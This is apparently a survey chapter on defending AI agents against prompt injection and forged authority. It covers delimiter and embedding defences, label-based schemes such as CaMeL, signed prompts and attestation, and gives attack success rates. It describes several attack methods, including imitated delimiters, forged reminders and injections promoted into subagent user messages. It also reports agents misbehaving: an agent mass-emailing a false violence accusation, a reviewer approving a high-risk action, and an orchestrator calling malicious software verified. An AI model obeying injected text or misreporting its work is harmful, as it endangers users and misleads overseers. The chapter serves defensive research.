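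The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 covers a harder case, because Anthropic did sometimes add reminders to Claude's conversations. Users can put tagged text at the end of their own messages and attribute it to Anthropic. The prompt therefore says that Anthropic will never send reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions, and that Claude should be cautious about tagged text that pushes it to act against its values. This lets Claude reject the most dangerous forgeries by their content, without working out who wrote them. It doesn't help Claude detect a forged reminder that contains an instruction Anthropic might plausibly give. These documents also state what Claude should do and don't measure its actual behavior.

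### When acting on an unverified claim is reasonable

An agent that demanded proof of every claim would be almost useless, and often the claim makes no difference to how the agent should respond. If someone who says they are an accountant asks Maya's agent what an invoice number is, the agent can explain, because it would explain this to anyone. The constitution makes a related distinction when it tells Claude to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

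The reason for that asymmetry is the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a claim is genuine, B the benefit of acting on a genuine claim, and H the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if

p > H ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a late payment costs the firm €10, and a payment to a thief costs it €480. Someone claiming to be Maya asks the agent to pay the invoice into a new account today. B is €10 and H is €480, so the agent should be about 98% sure before it pays. If the person asks it to hold the payment until tomorrow because the account looks suspicious, B is €480 and H is €10, so the agent needs to be only about 2% sure. It can hold the payment on a weak claim and use the time to ask the real Maya.

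This reasoning applies to a single inexpensive delay. But an attacker who can stop one payment with an unverified warning can stop every payment, and the harm then grows well beyond €10. A request can also sound cautious while asking for something drastic. After the two-week study had ended, a researcher again posed as Chris, falsely told Ash that a named person was planning violence, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list within minutes. Only an unrelated suspension of its account kept it from also posting the accusation on a social network for AI agents.

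## Provenance fixed by the channel

The harness in Maya's session opened the invoice itself, so it has a record of where the text came from that nothing in the invoice can alter. *Channel provenance* rests on such records: a text's authority follows from the input path by which it arrived, as logged by software that its author cannot influence. If c(x) is the path of a text x, and a assigns a level of authority to each path, then

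authority(x) = a(c(x))

The right-hand side does not include the wording of x. The printing company's text therefore has only the authority of a file, even if it imitates Maya's style, copies the chat template or invokes the CEO.

A harness can use the record in two ways. It can attach a signal to the text that tells the model which channel the text came from, and rely on the model to act on that signal. Or it can enforce limits outside the model by checking each action in ordinary code, so that a model that mistakes the invoice's text for an instruction from Maya still cannot make the payment.

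### Separate inputs for instructions and data

Injection attacks are older than language models. Early payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone over the voice line. A toy whistle from cereal boxes produced the same tone, and people used it to make free calls until the phone system moved its control signals to a separate channel. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) proposed the same remedy for applications that joined a developer's prompt and outside data into one string.

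StruQ takes the prompt and the data as separate inputs. Its front end puts reserved tokens around each part and deletes any text in the data that would be encoded as one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one such string can join the two halves of another.

A model has to learn what the reserved tokens mean, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on examples in this format. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the rest, they added a second instruction to the data part if there was one, sometimes after a made-up answer and imitated delimiters. The correct output was always the answer to the developer's prompt. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

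| Attack | Llama, standard | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, standard | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Made-up answer with near copies of the delimiters | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text that another language model tailored to the task | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with access to the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

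The near copies are a fair test of imitated markers, because they passed the filter and had almost always fooled the standard models. The tailored and optimised attacks did much better. Training on fixed kinds of injection evidently didn't prepare the models for text fitted to the task.

It is also unclear what the models learned from the delimiters. StruQ always puts the prompt before the data, in both training and testing. A model could therefore have resisted the simple attacks equally well by following the first instruction and ignoring any later one, without using the reserved tokens to tell a prompt from data. Wang and colleagues later found similar shortcuts in their own fine-tuned models. Putting the data first in some tests would have shown whether StruQ's models relied on this one.

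### Signals on every token

A delimiter marks only the edges of a passage, so the model has to track what lies between them. Other methods, such as Wang and colleagues' gap in the position numbers, mark the whole passage.

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to alter untrusted text so that its origin stands out: putting delimiters around it, repeating a mark throughout it, or converting all of it to another encoding. The harness alters the invoice after the printing company writes it, so the company can't leave the mark out.

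But the mark may help for reasons unrelated to provenance. Google tested a version that inserted a control token into emails every eight characters, along with a warning in the system instruction. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this defense worked mainly by breaking the attackers' trigger phrases into different tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model used the mark to identify the source of the text.

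Segment embeddings leave the text alone. To each token's learned vector, *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second one for the token's place in the hierarchy:

input vector = E_token[x] + E_segment[h]

Here x is the token and h is a number from 0 to 3 that the harness assigns. Every token of the invoice would carry the same segment vector, including the tokens of an imitated marker. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, the average gains in accuracy under attack were up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another, which is an improvement but far from a solution.

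Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a signal supplied only at the input loses its effect on the way through the model. They therefore add it again at every layer:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

where xᵢⱼ is the model's representation of token i at layer j, kᵢ is the token's privilege level, and Sⱼ is a small table of learned vectors for that layer. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama with three levels, the tables add about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005%.

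Kariyappa and Suh compared three signals under the same training, using attacks optimised with access to each model's internals. They trained every model either on correct answers alone or on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and training | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Signal at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, correct answers | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
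| Llama-3.2-3B, answer pairs | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, correct answers | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, answer pairs | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer pairs | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Adding the signal at every layer worked best in all six comparisons. Kariyappa and Suh report an advantage of 1.6 to 9.2 times over the next best signal, though the figures in the bottom row of their table give only 1.4. Marking every input token with segment embeddings is not always an improvement over delimiters, since it did worse on the smallest model.

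These results provide little evidence about imitated formatting. Kariyappa and Suh tested made-up answers, but that attack fooled even their undefended models at most 3.8% of the time, which left almost no room for the defence to improve on them. They also tested only one injected command, to print one phrase, and only single-turn conversations. They did not test a genuine reserved token appearing in a tool result, which many tokenizers allow by default. The token would open a user message while its added vector marked it as data, and the model's response would depend on which signal had more influence.

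### One stream for each role

A more radical change is to stop putting the roles in one sequence. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, give each role its own column of tokens. At every step the model reads one token from each input column and writes one to each output column. A learned vector identifies the column, much as a segment embedding would:

x(h, t) = Embed(token t of stream h) + e(h)

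Each stream also has its own position numbers, starting from zero, so the first word of the firm's policy and the first word of Maya's request have the same position. This removes the cue that the closeness shortcut relies on.

Su and colleagues trained two small base models on the same instructions, arranged either in one stream or in several. The training included no attacks. The table gives attack success rates, rounded to whole numbers.

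| Attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, several | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust | 76% | 55% | 75% | 47% |
| Gandalf | 98% | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Injections in data, from StruQ | 76% | 42% | 81% | 42% |

The design cut successful data injections almost by half without showing the model any attacks, which is impressive, but two in five still worked. Putting the streams in separate columns does not isolate their contents inside the model, because every stream can attend to earlier tokens in all the others, as it must if the agent is to use the invoice. The design changes the layout, the position numbers and the embeddings together, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. Su and colleagues suggest one-way attention between some streams as a further step, but have not tested it for security.

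### CaMeL: checking the action instead of the text

All the methods so far leave the last word to the model. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, gives it to ordinary code. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe CaMeL's parts, which would handle Maya's invoice like this:

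1. The planning model reads Maya's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program: open the invoice, find the amount and the account, pay.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It opens the invoice and stores the text in a variable, together with a label that records where the text came from and who may receive it.
3. A quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount and the account number. It cannot call tools or change the program.
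4. The interpreter gives both values the invoice's label, because they depend on the invoice.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for the payment tool. If the policy accepts account numbers only from Maya or the firm's own records, the payment does not go through.

Even if the line about the new account fooled the quarantined model completely, it could not add a step to the program. It could change the account number, which the policy check is meant to catch. The firm could also write its €500 rule into the policy as a comparison of two numbers, which no later message could persuade the agent to ignore.

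Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rules for labels in general form. In the simplest scheme a value is either trusted or untrusted, with untrusted counting as the higher label, and a value z computed from x and y takes the higher of their labels:

label(z) = max[label(x), label(y)]

A call to a tool f with arguments a₁, …, aₙ may go ahead if

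label(context) ≤ limit(f), and label(aᵢ) ≤ limit(aᵢ) for every i

The context is everything the model had read when it chose the call. A second kind of label lists the people who may read a value. When two values are combined, only people who may read both values may read the result. If Maya and the accountant may read the invoice and the bank balance, but the printing company may read only the invoice, then an email that draws on both may go only to Maya and the accountant.

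Under these rules, a single web page can make everything an agent does afterwards untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. CaMeL avoids this by hiding the contents of variables from the planning model, but then the plan cannot depend on what the agent finds. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the planning model open a variable, but from then on the model's context is untrusted and it can no longer take consequential actions without approval.

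### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues report that these designs complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo than undefended agents, but they consider the comparison unfair because the benchmark lets undefended agents take consequential actions without asking a person, as they would have to in real deployments. They counted only the tasks that an agent could finish without approval. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, an agent that must ask before every consequential action finished 24% of tasks, and FIDES finished 50%. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59%, because its planning model can use the labels and policies to avoid prohibited steps.

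Girrens and Wang measured the fixed plan and the label checks separately. Their system, SPA, writes a complete plan, checks every flow of data in it before any tool runs, and never revises it. The results on AgentDojo, with GPT-5.4-nano, were:

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan and label checks | 29% | 0% |

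On these figures, the fixed plan provides nearly all the protection. The label checks lowered task completion by 24 points and stopped four attacks out of 949, all on one banking task. The checks are still useful because a fixed plan would pass a false account number to the payment tool. A benchmark built around false values would test the labels better.

In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) extend labels to the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands on a computer. They make the worst-case assumption that once an attacker's text reaches the model, the attacker dictates everything the model outputs, so how well the model tells sources apart makes no difference. They ran 17 office tasks three times each with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, both with nobody to approve blocked actions and with an ideal approver.

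| Defence | Completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver | Completed, with approver | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 94% | 100% | 96% | 6.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0% | 47% | 0 |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 35% | 0% | 61% | 1.8 |
| FLOWSH | 59% | 0% | 88% | 1.2 |

Labelling only the agent's context means treating the output of every command as both untrusted and secret. FLOWSH does better because it tracks which files and sites each command reads. Without an approver, it completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. The runs it couldn't complete were therefore all ones that involved outside information, the kind of work people most want agents for. Assuming an ideal approver is also generous, since Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve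 about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

Other systems from 2026 carry labels into new settings. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SPIDES, which labels the elements of a web page and checks an agent's clicks and typing, and multi-CaMeL, which keeps instructions and tool data on separate channels when one agent passes work to another. A third system, SafeFlow, uses a model to annotate risks, so part of its protection again depends on how a model reads the text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the dual-LLM pattern by letting a model that has read untrusted text keep using tools, within the limits the labels set. *APPA* (2026) treats the model itself as untrusted and looks for permitted ways to continue when a check blocks the agent.

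### Pasted text and delegated authority

Suppose Maya copies a stranger's email into her message and adds, "Please deal with this." The whole message arrives through her channel, so the stranger's words carry her authority. Kolluri and colleagues, like Girrens and Wang, trust the user's entire message and treat attacks inside it as out of scope. A CaMeL planner would read the stranger's email as part of Maya's request and could write the stranger's instructions into the program.

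OpenAI's rule that quoted text has no authority gives the right answer here, but the model has to guess where the quotation begins and ends. Channel provenance should make that guess unnecessary. A harness could put pasted and attached text in a separate channel that has no authority until Maya grants some. Even so, the clipboard shows only whether she pasted the text, not who wrote it. She may have pasted her own notes or retyped the stranger's words.

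The opposite problem arises when Maya writes, "Follow the instructions in this file." The file should now have authority, but CaMeL cannot give it any because CaMeL's plan is not allowed to depend on the file's contents. Prudentia can ask the user to *endorse* a text, which changes its label to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential action. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

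But the endorsement covers the whole email. If somebody has slipped in an eleventh item and Maya doesn't read closely, that item gets her authority too. Separate approvals would have shown her the item on its own, though perhaps after she had stopped paying attention. Girrens and Wang propose labels for individual fields and endorsements of limited scope as future work. With those, Maya could accept the amount on an invoice without accepting the account number.

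### Saved notes and subagents

Text can also gain standing as the harness moves it. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) defines two forms of this. An attacker's text can enter a higher role, or it can enter a context that lasts longer or reaches further. Both can happen with a saved note. If the agent wrote Maya's note after reading a web page, the page's influence outlasts the session, and the harness now presents the note in a user message.

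SPA and FLOWSH both address this by saving the label along with the content. SPA shows later planners only a description of a saved result, then restores the value with its original label during execution. FLOWSH stores the label with the file, so it is still available in a new session. Girrens and Wang tested saved results by splitting AgentDojo's tasks into several requests. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs with label checks, and in only 0.6% when there were no checks and later planners could read the saved values. They acknowledge that the attacks were a weak test of delayed injection.

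A saved label can also go out of date. If Maya leaves the firm, her note is still authentic, but it should no longer bind the agent. If the harness had stored only "trusted", the agent would keep following the note. Storing her name instead would let the harness look up her current authority each time.

*When Context Gets Root* describes how a harness can lose all record of where text came from. Coding agents can hand part of a job to a subagent, which runs in a separate session with its own context. The main agent writes the assignment, and the harness delivers it as a user message. If the main agent took the assignment from a file, the file's text now has a genuine user tag, even though nobody imitated a tag and no model misread one.

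The study tried 13 harmful goals on six coding harnesses, with up to ten attempts at each. While the instructions stayed in tool text, each attack method achieved at most seven goals on Gemini CLI and at most one on each of the other five harnesses. Once the harness moved the instructions into a user message, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all six. Three of the harnesses have a second model that reviews risky actions, but the attacks succeeded on those too. In one case the reviewer rated an action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

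This suggests that current models give a genuine user tag a lot of weight. But the subagent also started without the context that had made the main agent suspicious, which may also explain the result. Delivering the same assignment to a fresh subagent as a tool result would separate the two effects.

A harness could prevent the problem by never giving a text a higher level than the one it first arrived at. But the main agent usually writes the assignment in its own words, so the harness would need the rule for computed values and would have to treat everything the agent writes after opening the file as untrusted. Even a faithful summary of Maya's request would then reach the subagent without her authority.

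### What the record leaves open

A channel proves how a text reached the harness, as long as the harness keeps accurate records, but not who wrote it. All of Maya's email arrives through the same channel, whoever sent it, so telling the senders apart takes further evidence, such as a signature. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a known origin doesn't make a text safe or correct either.

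A party with real authority can also misuse it. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a checker outside the model in 1,350 sandbox trials. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and the agents removed no files that their permits did not cover. Leong describes this as a test that the code works, not an estimate of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts. In 42 of the trials, a deputy with a valid permit tried to misuse it to get files deleted, and in 31 it succeeded because the permit was genuine and covered those files.

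## Provenance proved by cryptography

The harness's records show that a message came by email, but not whether Maya or a thief wrote it. A *digital signature* can supply that evidence because it travels with the message through any channel. Maya keeps a private key, a long secret number, and the firm's directory lists her matching public key. Her software computes the signature from the private key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, but forging a signature without the private key would take far more computing power than anyone has.

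Signing software usually works on a *hash* of the message, a short number that a fixed procedure computes from the text. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash. In symbols:

signature = Sign(private key, H(message))

Verify(public key, H(message), signature) = valid or invalid

A *message authentication code* does a similar job with a single secret key that the sender and the checker share. HMAC, a common type, uses a hash function to compute the code from the key and the message. It is faster than a signature, but anyone who can check a code can also make one. That is fine between two programs that the firm runs, but it would not prove to a bank that an order came from Maya, since the program that checked the code could have written the order.

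Neither method prevents a *replay*, in which somebody copies a genuine message and sends it again. The copy is identical to the original, so its signature is also valid. The usual defence is a *nonce*, a number that the sender uses only once and signs along with the message. The receiver keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and rejects any message that reuses one.

### One signed instruction

Suppose Maya's request to pay the printing invoice leaves her computer as a signed record:

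| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Maya |
| Instruction | Pay the printing invoice into the company's usual account |
| Content hash | H(instruction) |
| Scope | One payment to the printing company, at most €480 |
| Expiry | Today at 18:00 |
| Nonce | 52817 |
| Signature | Sign(Maya's private key, H(all the fields above)) |

A gateway, a program that sits between the senders and the agent, makes these checks in order:

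1. It looks up Maya's public key in the firm's directory. A key that came with the message would prove nothing, because a thief could send one that fits the thief's own signature.
2. It computes the hash of the instruction and compares it with the content hash.
3. It verifies the signature over all the fields.
4. It compares the expiry time with the clock.
5. It looks for the nonce in its list and, if the nonce is new, adds it.
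6. It checks that Maya may order such a payment. When the agent later calls the payment tool, it also checks that the call is within the scope.

If a thief changes "usual account" to "new account", the second check fails. The thief can recompute the content hash, which takes no key, but then the third check fails because Maya signed the old hash. If the thief instead resends the untouched record at 17:00, the first four checks pass and only the nonce check prevents a second payment. After 18:00 the expiry check would fail, so the gateway can delete each nonce once its record has expired. The gateway should list a nonce only after verifying the signature, because otherwise anyone who had seen Maya's nonce could block her real request by sending a forgery with the same nonce first.

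One of these checks is easy to leave out. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which each request to use a tool carries a signed credential. The signature covers the request's identifier, so a credential moved to another request fails. But an exact resubmission passes, because the prototype keeps no record of used identifiers and its credentials never expire. The signature also doesn't cover the requested operation, so a separate policy has to check that.

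### Who checks, and what the model sees

Several proposals apply these ideas to language models. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) relies on the model to recognise a secret word, and *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) relies on a program that reads the model's answer. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) moves the check to a gateway, and *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) moves it to the tools.

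| Proposal | What does the checking | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-Prompt | The model | A secret word in place of a sensitive command |
| FATH | A parser that reads the model's answer | Unpredictable tags around the user's request and the outside text |
| Prompt Fencing | A gateway in front of the model | A fence around each passage, with a trust rating |
| Authenticated prompts | A checkpoint at each tool | Ordinary text, since the signatures matter only when the agent calls a tool |

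Only Prompt Fencing and authenticated prompts use actual digital signatures. Suo's system instead uses an encoder that replaces "delete" in an authorised user's request with the meaningless string "toeowx", and the model issues a deletion command only when it sees that string. On a small set of Suo's own test sentences, attackers who wrote "delete" never succeeded. A version built on GPT-4 handled all the users' signed commands correctly, while a fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, handled 73 to 100% correctly, depending on the type of sentence.

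None of those attackers knew the string, though. The string works more like a password than a signature. The same string would authorise deleting any file, so it doesn't identify the file the user meant. The model also has to read it in every request and might repeat it to somebody. If a user pasted a stranger's email into a request, the encoder would probably convert the stranger's "delete" as well.

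### Tags that nobody had to forge

FATH uses HMAC to generate five new tags for every query. Two of them mark the user's request and the outside text. The model has to answer every instruction, including any in the outside text, and put its reasoning, its answer to the user and its answers to anyone else inside the other three. A parser then passes on only the answer to the user. FATH uses HMAC to make the tags unpredictable, and no program checks an HMAC computed over a message's content.

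Wang and colleagues tested FATH on GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Attackers who didn't know about the defence succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 10% on Llama. In an adaptive test, the attackers invented tags and told the model to put its answer to their instructions in the authorised section. This never worked on GPT-3.5, but it worked 26 to 34% of the time on Llama. The attackers didn't have to know the real tags, because the model itself put the answer inside them.

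Removing parts of the defence on GPT-3.5 also showed that most of the protection came from the model following instructions. The adaptive attack succeeded 6 to 18% of the time without the unpredictable tags, and 34 to 56% of the time without the written policy that told the model how to sort its answers. The defence also lowered the quality of answers when there was no attack. GPT-3.5 rated them from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 8.3 to 6.7 for Llama's answers and from 7.9 to 6.9 for GPT-3.5's own.

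### Fences with a trust rating

Prompt Fencing wraps every passage in a fence that states its type, its source, the time and a rating such as "trusted" or "untrusted". The signature covers both the passage C and this metadata M:

signature = Sign(private key, H(C followed by M))

The gateway verifies every fence and rejects the whole prompt if any fails. The cryptography adds about 2 milliseconds per request, while the models took around 5 seconds to answer.

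No current model has been trained on such fences, so Peh simulated awareness of them by adding instructions to obey only trusted passages. The models had to rate restaurant reviews, and the attacks contained text that faked the end of a review, followed by a demand for a top rating. Without fences, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the fences and the instructions, none did.

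That result is weak evidence that the signatures helped. Peh added the fences and the instructions together, and none of the 300 attacks tried to forge a fence, so unsigned fences with the same instructions might have done equally well. The attacks were also all variations on one idea. Peh calls the results a proof of concept and says models would need training to respect the fences consistently.

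The signatures themselves were tested against only one forgery, a fake trusted fence inside a review, which the gateway rejected. Peh's verification procedure would not catch a replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine trusted fence from an old prompt into a new one, because it never compares the signed time with the clock and uses no nonce. Rejecting the whole prompt would also let a printing company stop Maya's agent from working by putting one broken fence in its invoice.

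### Signatures that pass from one instruction to the next

An agent turns one request into many smaller ones. From Maya's request it might derive "open the invoice" and then "pay €480". In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the agent signs each derived instruction, which also carries the signatures of its parent and of the original request. Each one has a policy that lists allowed and denied resources, and a derived policy can only become stricter:

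allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

denied(child) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

So anything Maya's original policy denies stays denied, no matter how many steps the agent adds. The checkpoint at each tool verifies the signature and applies the policy before the tool runs.

The agent's memory gets similar protection from a *hash chain*. After each step, the system computes a new hash from the old one, the signature σ on the tool call, and the result:

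Hₙ₊₁ = H(Hₙ followed by σ followed by the result)

If somebody later alters or inserts an entry, the hashes no longer match. A sequence number that rises with each step serves the same purpose as a nonce.

The agent signs these derived instructions with its own key, so if the invoice fools it, it will put a valid signature on "pay into the new account". Only the policy can then stop the payment, and a policy that allows any payment under €500 would not. The hash chain has the same limit, because it would record the invoice's false claim unchanged. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method doesn't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. They also offer an optional check in which a language model compares each step with the original request, but they treat it as advice, not as a security boundary.

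They report detecting 100% of attacks, with no false positives, across six categories that they defined themselves. They describe one representative attack for each category and don't say how many trials they ran. They call the six categories exhaustive, but the design cannot detect an attack that stays within the policy, like the payment to the new account. The figure is best read as a sign that the checks work on the cases the authors built them for.

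### Why a verified label is still a cue

The trouble with FATH and Prompt Fencing goes deeper than small tests. It follows from four premises:

1. A language model cannot reliably verify a signature itself.
2. Other software must therefore do it.
3. If the model is to use the result, the result has to enter the model's input.
4. A model may give that part of its input too little weight, as it may with any other cue.

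If all four hold, the strength of the signature doesn't carry over to the model's behaviour. Let f be the chance that a forgery passes the check, and d the chance that the model obeys an instruction that the software has correctly marked as untrusted. If the model obeys every forgery that passes, the attack succeeds with probability

f + (1 − f) × d

With a sound signature scheme, f is practically zero, so the attack success rate depends almost entirely on d. If the model obeys 5% of the instructions marked untrusted, attacks succeed 5% of the time, and better cryptography will not lower that rate.

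The premise that a language model can't reliably check a signature itself is hard to dispute. Checking a signature in Ed25519, the scheme that Peh and Ali both use, takes thousands of exact calculations on numbers of up to 77 digits, and a single wrong digit makes the result wrong. An agent could run a verification program instead, but then the program does the checking and the model reads its output. An injection could also cause the agent not to run the program.

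The harness could give the model the result of the cryptographic check as a special token, or as a vector added to every token of the passage, instead of as words. An outsider cannot type either one, which protects the result from forgery, but the model still has to act on it.

The argument is weakest on how much weight models give the mark, which is an empirical question. Peh's models ignored all 300 attacks, so a model can follow such marks when the attack is simple. FATH's results on Llama show that a model can fail to follow them under an adaptive attack, and in Liao's experiments an "untrusted" marker removed less than half of a statement's influence. An attacker can also avoid forging a fence by writing in an invoice, in plain words, that the firm's gateway has verified it. The gateway then has no fence to reject, and Kumar and Chopra found that the word "verified" sways many models.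 Models trained on genuine marks might do much better, but neither Peh nor Wang and colleagues trained one.

### Acting on the result outside the model

The best reply to this argument is to avoid relying on the model at all. The software that verifies signatures can also remove unsigned text before the model reads it, or block tool calls that no signed instruction authorises. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a controller that separates signed instructions from the rest of a request, and the rest cannot authorise any action. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, apply a similar rule wherever prompts, tools, data or context cross a boundary, and reject any operation without valid proof. Tretyakov (2026), in *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents*, proposes signing model inputs as software is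 signed, with a checkpoint that verifies them before they enter the context.

Companies already sign some of the text that their own models produce. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its servers can verify it when a developer sends it back in a later request. Google does the same for Gemini's reasoning and tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing. Because the servers do the checking, the model doesn't have to judge where the text came from. But the checks cover only what a developer sends back as the model's own reasoning or tool calls, so they don't apply to text in user messages that merely sounds like reasoning, such as the passages Ye and colleagues used.

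Leong provides some evidence for removing unsigned text. In four multi-turn scenarios, agents running on 37 models issued a harmful deletion command in 45.2% of trials on average. When Leong replaced the unsigned content with a notice before the model saw it, the rate fell to 2.5%. Teaching models to spot false claims of authority would not have the same effect, because in another of Leong's tests, all ten models carried out a casual deletion request that gave a reason but claimed no authority.

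Leong's external checker also faced 83 attempts to delete files outside a permit's scope. Of these, 34 used links to disguise a file's real location, which would have got them past a simple check of the path, but the checker blocked them all. A separate set of 473 attacks on the checker exposed one flaw, which was in the code rather than the cryptography, and Leong then fixed it.

### What blocking costs

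Almost everything an agent reads is unsigned, including web pages, most email and the printing company's invoice. If the gateway removed all unsigned text, Maya's agent could not find out how much to pay. If the gateway let the agent read the invoice but required a signed instruction for every payment, Maya would have to sign each amount and account herself, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

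Ali and colleagues measured some of these costs and benefits with 2,000 synthetic requests. Checking credentials stopped all 101 requests that used compromised credentials, which the ordinary policy rules could let through. Prompt injections still partly succeeded in every version of the system, as expected, because a fooled agent makes its request with its own genuine credentials. The policy rules also refused about 4% of legitimate requests. The researchers designed each type of attack to be visible to the control meant to stop it, so these figures are mostly evidence that the controls work as intended.

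Ali and colleagues tested a rule on AgentDojo that needs no signature. Any recipient, account or web address in a consequential tool call had to appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory. This blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that had side effects and left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected. The test replayed prepared tool calls without running a model, so it could not show how an agent would respond to a refusal. The rule would protect Maya from paying into the new account on the invoice, but it would also stop her from paying a new supplier's first invoice unless she typed in the account number.

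### When a proven name raised the harm

Proof of identity can also make matters worse if a model trusts a proven name too much. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using agents that hand work to subagents. The main agent, called the *orchestrator*, chose among four subagents and could change files only through them. One subagent had a hidden risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction in a file, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator saw a roster that listed something about each subagent, such as its model's name or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. Because the roster was separate from the models, the researchers could swap its labels.

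Mao and colleagues built 1,890 tasks from 30 risky situations and ran them with eight orchestrator models in three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), which gave 27,826 valid runs. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The share of tasks in which that response governed what the agents did rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the examples they print, the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

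When another subagent contradicted the risky response, orchestrators still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases on average. In one run, the roster truthfully listed a subagent as a member of the orchestrator's family. That subagent had to document software that contained malicious instructions, and it left them active. A second subagent warned about this, but the orchestrator sent the warning back to the first subagent and left it in charge. The final report described the software as verified.

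An obvious remedy for false labels is to prove which labels are true. Mao and colleagues tried this with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. Their software compared each subagent's provider and model with a trusted list, rejected any mismatch, and confirmed the identity to the orchestrator. This *attestation* gave the orchestrator the same kind of assurance as a signature, but used an ordinary software check. They also tried hiding the names, and requiring a fresh check of the evidence before every change to the files. The table shows the harm remaining at the end of a task, on a scale from 0 to 100.

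| Harness | No defence | Names hidden | Names attested | Evidence check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised the final harm in all three harnesses, clearly in OpenCode, less in Pi and negligibly in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute the rise to attestation keeping the identity cue and making it more credible. This is plausible, but they tested attestation with only one orchestrator and did not separately measure its trust in the names. The harm scores also came from a language model, whose agreement with human experts was reasonable but imperfect.

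Hiding the names helped more consistently than attestation. Across eight measures of failure in three harnesses, hiding the names improved 20 of 24 results, while attestation improved 11. With the names hidden, the orchestrator missed fewer security risks in every harness, but final harm rose slightly in two. Hiding names also removes information that an orchestrator could use to assign hard tasks to capable models, and in OpenCode it raised the average time per task from 153 to 270 seconds.

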